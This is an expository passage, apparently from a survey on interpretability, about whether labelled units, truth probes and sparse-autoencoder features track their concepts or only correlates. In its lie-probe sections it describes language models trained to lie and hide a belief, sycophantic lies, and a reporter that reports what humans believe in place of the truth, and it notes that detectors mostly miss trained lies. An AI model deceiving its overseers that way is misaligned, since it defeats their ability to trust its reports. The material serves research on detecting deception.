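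Better task accuracy can even be a sign that the labels are incomplete. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several predictors on the annotated concepts alone before training a bottleneck, to see how much of the task those concepts can explain. If the finished bottleneck does clearly better than the best of these predictors, its units probably carry information that their names leave out. The car's operator can't use this check, because her three concepts already determine when to stop. She would have to hold one concept fixed, vary the others, and see whether the score of the fixed concept's unit changes.

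## Whether a label follows the concept or its correlates

A unit with no leakage can still be mislabelled. It may detect a correlate, a property that usually accompanies the intended concept in the training data but can occur without it. Suppose that 95% of the car's frames contain both a pedestrian and a crossing or neither, and the other 5% contain only one of them. A perfect crossing detector labelled "pedestrian" is then right in 95% of frames. In a town where only half the frames contain both or neither, it is right in 50%, no better than a coin toss.

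If a unit detects only the correlate, its accuracy equals the rate at which the correlate and the concept agree. That rate is the same in test frames from the same source as the training frames, so a larger test set would only measure the 95% accuracy more precisely. The table compares the crossing detector with a real pedestrian detector that makes random mistakes in 5% of frames.

| Frames | Crossing detector | Pedestrian detector with random mistakes |
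|---|---|---|
| 950 where crossing and pedestrian agree | 100% | 95% |
| 50 where they disagree | 0% | 95% |
| All 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| New town, where they agree half the time | 50% | 95% |

The 50 frames in the second row distinguish the two units. But someone has to mark crossings as well as pedestrians to find those frames, and there is little reason to do that without already suspecting that a unit responds to crossings. Training may even favour the wrong unit. Painted stripes vary less in appearance than people do, so a network could probably reach 95% sooner by learning the stripes.

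Training on concept annotations does not ensure that a unit follows the labeled concept rather than its correlates. Sinha and Zhang report that Raman and colleagues masked the part of an image that contained a concept and found that concept bottleneck models still predicted the concept. The models must have been relying on the rest of the image, as a network does when it predicts a bird's wing pattern from its head. Such a network will be wrong about birds whose wing pattern is unusual for their head, and these are the birds people most need to check.

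### Early probes for truth

Researchers have tested truth probes more thoroughly than most labelled features. A probe that reliably detected when a language model was stating something it represented as false would be very useful, and true statements differ from false ones in many ways besides being true. For example, they may use more familiar wording or agree more often with the reader's views.

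In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations for true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals, and reported that the probes also worked on new subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and tested the probes on negated statements. A probe for truth should classify "Paris is not in France" as accurately as "Paris is in France". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20% on the negated statements.

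A different approach does without annotated truths. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried that a model trained on human ratings may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe reads the activations for both texts and gives each a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

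$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out giving 0.5 to both. Burns and colleagues thought that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. The probe also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

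This is the view that rules fix meaning, applied to truth, and it has the same weakness. Reversing every answer leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can't tell which end of its scale is "true". (Burns and colleagues scored it by whichever assignment was more accurate.) Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let the probe output

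$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h.$$

Both terms are then zero. Every such property fits the conditions as well as truth does, so which one a probe learns depends on which is easiest to find in the activations.

The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many of the 50 training runs, the probe learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also picked up the random words.

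In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each film. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model further trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. But in another experiment, almost half of the probes learned Alice's opinion on the questions her views affected, even though the prompt described those views only in general terms.

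*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to an assumption in the method. Before training, the method removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but that difference may be something else.

### Topics, wording and models

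Later work has mostly returned to annotated statements and tested how well a truth probe generalizes beyond the statements it was trained on. Generalization to negated statements depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of that kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time.

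A probe with an AUC of 0 separates true from false statements as well as one with an AUC of 1, but with the labels reversed. These probes probably detect whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a statement true if it lacks "not" and false if it contains it. Probes deeper in the network worked on both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the non-reversing direction accounted for the larger share.

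*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the earlier failures on negation were due more to the language models than to the probes. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations and less well to question-answering benchmarks. The two explanations are compatible, since a stronger model may separate truth from word association more completely or in an earlier layer. Either way, the label "truth" was wrong for some probes that scored almost perfectly on their own test set.

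A probe's success on new statements could also come partly from wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this by training a second classifier on the same statements as the probe, using only short runs of words and no access to the model. It checks the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. On most of their datasets, wording alone did little better than guessing, which counts in the probes' favour. The results were very different when the training statements said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said that one was smaller.

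| Trained on "larger than", tested on "smaller than" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wording alone | 0.00 |
| Probe on Llama-2-13B | 0.07 |
| Probe on Llama-2-70B | 0.55 |

The wording classifier probably learned that a statement is true if it begins with a large number, a rule that gives exactly the wrong answer once "smaller" replaces "larger". The probe on the smaller model was wrong nearly as consistently, so it seems to have also learned something about the size of the numbers. The probe on the larger model had clearly found something else but was still only slightly better than guessing.

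The instructions around a statement also affect the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions found in the two cases were almost at right angles, and at some layers probes trained on bare statements did much worse on statements that followed the question. Probes could also do poorly on more complicated statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the first probe had failed to detect information that was present.

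When a probe fails on new wording, the problem could be in the probe or in the network. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated the two by retraining their probes on the altered text. They added typing errors, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, and translated statements into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The retrained probes scored lower as the text became less familiar to the model. This held across four families of models, and in Llama it held even for questions that the model answered correctly. These probes therefore had less of a truth signal to find in oddly worded statements, and choosing better training examples would not fully fix the label.

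Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes carried over among three datasets of general factual questions but mostly failed when moved between general facts, biology and arithmetic. Probes trained on six datasets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. Because most pairs of probe directions were far from parallel, the researchers concluded that each task has its own "geometry of truth".

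Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about some of the same failures. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They also argued that the angle between two directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ is misleading, because the activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of available dimensions. Their alternative weights each dimension by how much the test data vary, using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

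$$\frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Across pairs of datasets, this number accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one dataset's probe worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, which makes the result less surprising. A probe trained on the same kind of statement as the test dataset is nearly always right on it, so another probe that agrees with it will usually be right too. The measure does show that two probes can be nearly at right angles and still mostly agree. It is less useful for predicting how a probe will do on a new kind of statement, because calculating it requires a good probe for that kind.

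### What an annotator would believe

The correlate of truth that is hardest to separate from it is what a human annotator would believe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its owners train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people know the answer. A reporter could fit all these cases either by passing on what the AI has worked out about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the camera image misleads people, for example because a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens.

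The car's operator can break the link between pedestrians and crossings by having someone annotate an empty crossing. That remedy fails for the vault because the annotation records what somebody believes. Suppose that people are wrong about 1% of the training cases. A reporter that always gave the truth would differ from 1% of the annotations, while one that gave human beliefs would match them all, so training would favour the second. If the owners removed every one of those cases, both reporters would match the annotations equally well, and the outcome would depend on which was easier to learn.

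Searching for a concept without human labels does not obviously help. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes without such labels, and the probes still picked up the opinion of a character named Alice. They expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

Experimenters can build small versions of the problem in which they know something that the user in the scenario does not. Ying and colleagues built two. In the first, they asked the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. If the model changed its answer to match, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. In the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects falsehoods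 in this case, so they counted a true statement as the lie. On this set, a probe for literal truth should have an AUC near 0, and a probe for doing what the user expects should have one near 1.

Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both sets. They were close to useless for detecting sycophancy, and on the second set they seem to have tracked neither truth nor expectation consistently. One weakness of the sycophancy test is that a model sincerely persuaded by a supposed expert would also change its answer. But even if the changed answers were a mixture of lies and changes of mind, a good lie probe should have detected some of the lies.

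A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. That seems right for the kinds of statement they tested, but the combined probe had seen examples of every one of those kinds in training. Azizian and colleagues left a dataset out of training, which is closer to an operator's situation, and found that the wider training did not help enough. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained probe.

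They also found that training can change what a probe's direction correlates with. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama before chat training and 0.62 after it. An operator who tests a "truthful" probe on one version of a model would need to test it again after any further training.

### Lies that come from training

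A related question is whether a lie probe still works when the model's reason for lying is new. A probe's weights fit one network's activations, so comparing models usually means fitting a new probe to each. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) did this for 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told or encouraged the model to lie about a fact it knew, detection generally worked better on more capable models.

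They then trained models to lie without being told to. One model treats its user as a woman, for example by using feminine endings when it translates a diary entry into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers refitted the detectors to each model and compared their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

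| Detector | Lies that a prompt encouraged | Lies that came from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, which reads the activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads them as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

To find out why the scores fell, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these, so the further training had probably weakened it. The Apollo probe was near chance even on the prompted version, which suggests that it had never been a general lie detector. However, its AUC on the trained models was still 0.75, so it often ranked lies above honest answers, and part of its failure came from a badly placed threshold.

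The test has its own grounding problem, because a model that has learned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and checking this is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A probe that did not flag such a model would have failed the test but might have been right. For their own models, they relied mostly on the reasoning written before each answer, and also checked whether the hidden belief affected unrelated tasks. A second language model that read this reasoning scored 0.82 on the same measure at distinguishing trained lies from honest answers, although the choice of models favoured it.

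They also distinguish two uses for such a detector. A detector that follows a correlate of lying can serve as a warning that a model may be misbehaving, as long as other checks back it up. Stating with confidence what a model believes requires a detector that follows lying itself, and on these results no current detector is good enough for that. Someone using a detector only as a warning would do better to label it "worth investigating" than "lying".

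### Names that depend on the examples

When an operator names a unit after training, the name depends on which inputs she looked at, and most methods look only at those that excite the unit most. Lee and colleagues describe several that do this automatically for image networks. One compares a unit's top images with 20,000 common English words. Another, MILAN, looks at the image regions $E$ that excite the unit most and chooses the description $d$ with the highest value of

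$$\log P(d \mid E) - \log P(d)$$

which favours descriptions that suit these regions and would not suit just any picture. The second term keeps out empty names such as "an object", but nothing in the formula involves the images on which the unit responded weakly or not at all.

Mu and colleagues tried combinations of concepts as labels and found that a description such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" can match a unit better than a single word. Some improvement is to be expected, because the combinations they searched include the single words. Still, if a unit responds to "water OR river" but is labeled "river", the label won't predict its response to the sea.

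In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the concept a neuron appears to represent can depend on the text used to examine it. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. The top sentences from one collection of text often suggested a single, simple concept, but those from another collection suggested a different concept for the same neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to both song titles and legal terms would look like a song-title neuron in a collection with no legal texts.

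A better test checks a name for two kinds of error: the unit responds where the name doesn't apply, or it doesn't respond where the name does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues applied this test to explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each explanation had a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activity, and even those with the highest scores had high error rates.

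This test needs an independent judgement of where the name applies, which is often unavailable for the features of a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. It trains a sparse autoencoder on them and matches each dictionary entry to the true feature it resembles most. One can then calculate how often the feature is present when the entry fires, and how often the entry fires when the feature is present. The features have no English names, so a good result would show that an autoencoder can find true features, but not whether people describe them correctly.

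### Features that stay silent

Sparse autoencoders have a fault that makes the second kind of error likely. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues called it feature absorption. It affects properties that imply one another, as being a pig implies being a mammal. Let $d_{\text{mammal}}$ be the direction that the model uses for mammals in general, and $d_{\text{pig}}$ the direction for whatever is special about pigs. For a text about a pig, the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations

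$$h = d_{\text{mammal}} + d_{\text{pig}}$$

The autoencoder can rebuild $h$ exactly with two dictionary entries, one for the "mammal" direction and one for the "pig" direction. It can also do so by storing the sum of both directions in its "pig" entry and leaving the "mammal" entry off. Training penalises every active entry, so it favours the solution with only one. The entry that an operator has labelled "mammal" then means something like "mammal, except pigs", and may have further gaps for dogs and horses.

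Absorption does not affect the examples that led to the name. Every text that strongly activates the "mammal" entry is about a mammal, so checking the top examples again would only confirm the label. The gaps appear systematically, where a more specific entry can activate instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an entry for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once these have their own entries. An operator who used it to find figures in a company's accounts would miss many of them.

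Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the task of identifying a word's first letter, where anyone can check the answers. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of an entry that responds to 95% of words beginning with S and inexplicably misses the rest. To detect such gaps, researchers train an ordinary probe for the letter and find the words that the probe recognises but the main entry misses. If another entry is active on such a word and points in nearly the same direction as the probe, it has probably absorbed the case, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. The score is the share of cases absorbed in this way. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main entry misses three words out of ten and other entries cover all three, so the absorption is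 30%.

The original measure switched entries off to find the ones responsible. *SAEBench* instead calculates each entry's contribution to the probe's direction, which also catches cases where the main entry is merely weaker than it should be or where several entries each contribute part of the direction. Both measures need a good probe for the concept, which is easy to get for first letters. For a label such as "deceptive", an operator would need a probe she could trust to find deception, and with one she would have less need for the autoencoder.

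Making the dictionary smaller doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studied a case in which a second property appeared only with a first, in 20% of the first's occurrences. An autoencoder with a single entry mixed the two, and the entry's similarity to the second property was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. With two entries, the same setup leads to absorption. Because the second property never appears alone, the mixed entry is active no more often than a clean one, so checking when it is active would not reveal the mixture. If the two properties tend to exclude each other, the entry includes a negative amount of the second. The single entry therefore partly detects the correlated property as well, even when the data contain plenty of cases that separate the two.

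### The Pong agent

Named concepts can also help expose a correlate. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse et al., 2024) reports one in agents that learn to play the video game Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can play well by watching the paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent or stopped it from following the ball, agents that had seemed to master the game played badly, although the ball was still visible.

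In an ordinary network, it is hard to see that an agent is relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. A map of the pixels that influence the agent may highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents concept bottlenecks, with named quantities such as the positions of the objects and the distances between them, and turned the agents' behaviour into readable rules. The rules referred to the opponent's paddle where a person would expect the ball. The researchers could then remove the opponent from the list of concepts, which forced the agent to use the ball.

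In this case the assumption about the agent's strategy was wrong, but the labels were accurate. The quantity called "opponent's paddle" was the position of that paddle. If the network had computed a unit labelled "ball height" from the position of the opponent's paddle, the agent would have appeared to follow the ball, and readers of its rules would have been satisfied. A bottleneck can show that a model relies on a correlate if the correlate has its own accurate label. The driving model has no unit for crossings, so its stopping rule cannot show that "pedestrian" depends on them.

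### Tests that separate a concept from its correlates

The most direct test uses examples for which the concept and the suspected correlate imply different labels. For the car, these are people away from crossings and crossings without people. Negated statements separate truth from word association, and Ying and colleagues' dishonest character separates truth from the user's expectations. Reporting results on these examples separately is important because they are so rare in the original test set that the crossing detector gets none of them right and still scores 95% overall.

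Where such examples are hard to find, an operator can estimate how much the correlate could achieve alone, as the wording classifier did for truth probes. She could paint the people out of her frames, for instance, and train a new classifier to predict from what remains whether a pedestrian had been there. If it was right 95% of the time, she would know that the unit's own 95% was no evidence that it had found people. (The painting would have to leave no visible trace, or the classifier would learn to look for that.)

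Holding back whole categories of example from training is a less precise test, but it doesn't require guessing the correlates in advance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie probes on one kind of lie and also scores them on others, to see whether they detect lying in general. A much lower score on the other kinds suggests that the probe relied on something peculiar to its training examples, even if nobody can say what it was. A good score is harder to interpret, because the same correlate may be present in every category.

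An operator who knows of a correlate can add training examples that separate it from the concept, as with the mannequins. This worked for the truth probes trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets together. It cannot work in the same way when the correlate is what annotators believe, because they would mislabel the examples that separate their beliefs from the concept.

All of these methods depend on somebody having thought of the correlate, or at least having collected data in which the concept and the correlate appear separately. Examining a unit's mistakes can help reveal the correlate. An engineer who looked at the 50 frames that the crossing detector got wrong would soon notice that they showed either an empty crossing or a person with no crossing nearby. But if crossings and pedestrians had appeared together in every frame she had, the detector would have made no such mistakes,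 and she would have had no reason to think of crossings.

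## Whether changing a labelled feature changes behaviour as the label predicts

Suppose the car's operator has established that her "pedestrian" unit responds to pedestrians rather than crossings. She still doesn't know what the car does with the unit's output. To find out, she can change the output without changing the picture, which researchers call an intervention. If she activates the unit when the picture shows an empty road, the label predicts that the car will stop. If the car drives on, the label doesn't explain the car's driving, even if the unit detects pedestrians accurately.

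### Correcting, steering and swapping

The usual intervention in a concept bottleneck is to correct the model's concept estimates. A person looks at the image and replaces some of the estimates with the true values, and the rest of the model computes a new answer from the mix of true and estimated values. Suppose the frame for which the car's units gave 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian" really shows a pedestrian at a green light. Both estimates are wrong, but together they make the car stop, which is the right action. Correcting both units raises the probability of stopping to 1. Correcting only "red light" lowers it to 1 − (1 × 0.8) = 0.2, so the car drives at the pedestrian.

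A probe or a sparse autoencoder supplies a direction $v$ instead of a unit. To steer the model, the operator adds a multiple of that direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A researcher can weaken the feature with a negative $\alpha$ or delete it altogether, as in the test for singular and plural subjects. Choosing $\alpha$ is hard because a small value may change nothing, while a large one can push the activations outside the range the network ever produces, where almost any direction might change the output. Steering experiments therefore need a control that adds a random direction of the same length.

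Swapping avoids the choice of $\alpha$ by taking the feature's value from another input. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off at "John gave some milk to", GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, should continue with "Mary". Suppose someone has found a direction $v$, of length 1, and labelled it "position of the repeated name". The experimenter runs the model on a sentence A that introduces the names in the opposite order and records how far its activations lie along $v$. She then runs the original sentence, B, with that value in place of its own:

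$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. If the label is right, the model should now treat the names as if they had come in the other order and answer "John".

An operator can also enter wrong concept values on purpose. If a model bypasses its concept units to get its answers, neither correct nor wrong values will change its accuracy much. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared bottleneck models using both kinds of values. When all the values were wrong, a model called LDCBM lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers. The paper takes this as evidence that LDCBM bypasses its concepts less.

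### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Koh and colleagues showed that correcting the concept values in a bottleneck model can substantially improve its accuracy. They also noted that a concept need not cause the answer for this to work. For example, having black wings doesn't cause a bird to be a crow, but a model that uses wing colour as evidence should do better when someone corrects that colour. A correction therefore tests how the model uses a unit, not what the concept does in the world.

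Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied which corrections help most. On the bird photographs, they had to correct 43 of the 112 concepts to halve the error when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they started with the estimates closest to 0.5. Correcting every concept brought the error to zero.

The results were much worse on SkinCon, a set of skin images annotated with clinical concepts. Correcting every concept still left an error of about 29%. In models trained sequentially or jointly, corrections raised the average error, whichever concepts were corrected first. Shin and colleagues suspect that the dataset has too few concepts for the task and that leakage may contribute. For instance, correcting the leaky "striped" unit would erase the information its score carried about the species.

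A correction can also reveal that a concept's name means something different to a person than it does in the model. When annotators can't see a bird's wings, researchers commonly record "black wings" as 0. Shin and colleagues made corrections only on photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. But the procedure also set the unclear concepts to 0, and the error rose to more than seven times its starting value. The person who entered the 0 meant "not visible", but the rest of the model used it as evidence against every species with black wings.

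The black tern is a similar case. Most of its photographs show black underparts and a few show white ones, but the training data labelled them all black. If someone correctly enters "white" for a bird with white underparts, the model can name the wrong species, while entering "black" gives the right one. The model uses the unit to represent the species' usual colour, although the unit's label describes the bird in the photograph.

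### Four hundred clinical cases

Repairing a language model's mistakes is harder. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. They used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200, of which 132 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

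Two models wrote advice on each case. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is an ordinary language model, and Steerling-8B has named concepts just before its output layer. A program counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and Steerling-8B detected 51 (35%). But a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does, and they tried four ways to close it.

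- **Concept steering.** For each case, they picked the 20 concepts in Steerling-8B whose average activation differed most between detected and missed hazards. They set these concepts to fixed values between 0 and 1, and 0 worked best.
- **Sparse autoencoder steering.** They trained a dictionary of 16,384 entries on Qwen's activations and found 3,695 entries associated with hazards. They then held the top 20 at their average level in detected cases, or at twice that level.
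- **Logit lens and patching.** The logit lens applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations, to see which words they favour. Words such as "emergency" never came close to the top, even for detected hazards. The largest difference between detected and missed hazards appeared at layer 22, so the researchers added the average difference between the two groups' activations there.
- **Truthfulness separator vector.** They added a direction calculated in the same way at layer 23, where the probe had worked best.

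The last two methods are nearly the same intervention at neighbouring layers. The table gives the main results. For Steerling-8B, it includes only results from the cases the physician wrote.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: chosen concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: chosen concepts set near the top of their range in detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
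| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: top dictionary entries held at either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
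| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The chosen concepts did not differ significantly from random ones (p = 0.84). Only the directions from layers 22 and 23 did more good than harm, and only at high strength. Even the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time for a random control at strength 10, but the control at strength 5 suggests this direction does better than chance.

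### How far the clinical results reach

The probe's score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. Most hazards came from the physician's cases and most harmless cases from real messages, so a classifier that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little with the text, so it may rely partly on vocabulary and style. The probe's AUROC of 0.98 also isn't directly comparable with a detection rate of 45%. Accuracy over all 400 cases is a fairer comparison, and it was 96% for the probe and 70% for the model's advice.

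Part of that remaining gap comes from the keyword search, which didn't include phrases Qwen often used, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards were probably not missed. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison of steered and unsteered answers, because the same search scored both. That doesn't seem quite right, since the search would count a corrected error if steering only changed "the patient's provider" to "your doctor". The steering directions also came from comparing "detected" with "missed" cases, so they may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

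None of the four methods steered along the probe's direction. The direction added at layer 23 had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases. The study therefore does not show whether Qwen uses the feature the probe found, which anyone who had labelled that feature "hazard" would want to know.

The dictionary result is probably weak evidence about autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues attribute it to later layers compensating for the change. But their dictionary was trained on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four per entry. About 1,455 of its entries were active at each token, so changing 20 of them may have been too small an intervention.

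For Steerling-8B, the researchers chose 20 concepts by how their activations differed between detected and missed hazards, not by their names. Some may have been more active when the model missed a hazard, and nobody checked whether the labels were related to medicine. The best setting turned the concepts off rather than amplifying them. If a label such as "allergic reaction" is accurate, turning that concept off should make the model miss more allergic reactions, so correcting a missed one this way would count against the label. The chosen concepts also had almost the same average activation in detected cases (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051), so they had hardly any error to correct.

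The model was also a poor subject for this test because its advice depended very little on whether there was a hazard. It flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless cases. On the physician's cases, it detected 47 of 132 hazards. If an intervention had made it answer again at random with the same detection rate, we would expect it to correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. Intervening on random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections. Any disturbance of a model like this would produce similar results, whatever the labels meant.

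In their clinical study, Basu and colleagues describe Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts as medical. According to Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, the concepts come from web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, so most presumably have nothing to do with triage. Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's output. But the model uses at most 32 named concepts at a time, so more than 99.9% should be inactive by design.

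The same study cites Shin and colleagues for the idea that corrections may fail when a model has learned to send information around its concepts. That could happen in Steerling-8B, which has unnamed concepts and a remainder. But corrections also sometimes made answers worse in the bottlenecks that Shin and colleagues tested, where everything passes through the named units and no information can go around them.

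Madsen and colleagues are much more optimistic about steering. They propose that an operator trace a bad output to its concepts, look up similar training data, and then correct the behaviour by changing the concepts, without retraining. They call amplifying or suppressing a concept a simple edit, and the arithmetic is indeed simple. If $K_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $w_y$ holds the output layer's weights for the word $y$, then changing the concept's activation from $k_i$ to $\alpha$, with the rest of the sum fixed, changes the word's score by

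$$(\alpha - k_i)\; K_i \cdot w_y$$

This guarantees that the edit will favour certain words at that position, but not that the model's judgement will improve. Amplifying an "allergic reaction" feature could make the model write at length about allergies and still tell the patient to wait until Monday. So both groups could be right if steering is good at changing what a model talks about but poor at correcting its decisions. A direct test would choose concepts by their names, predict how each should change the advice, and count how often the predictions were correct.

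### Directions that work without being used

An intervention tests only a unit's effects, so even a successful one doesn't prove that its label is correct. The label also needs evidence about what makes the unit respond. If the car's operator sets the "pedestrian" unit to 1, the hand-written rule makes the car stop, whatever the unit detects. The crossing detector would pass this test, and so would the unit in the merged model that never comes on by itself.

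It might seem enough to ask for both kinds of evidence. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can provide both although the network doesn't use it. They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

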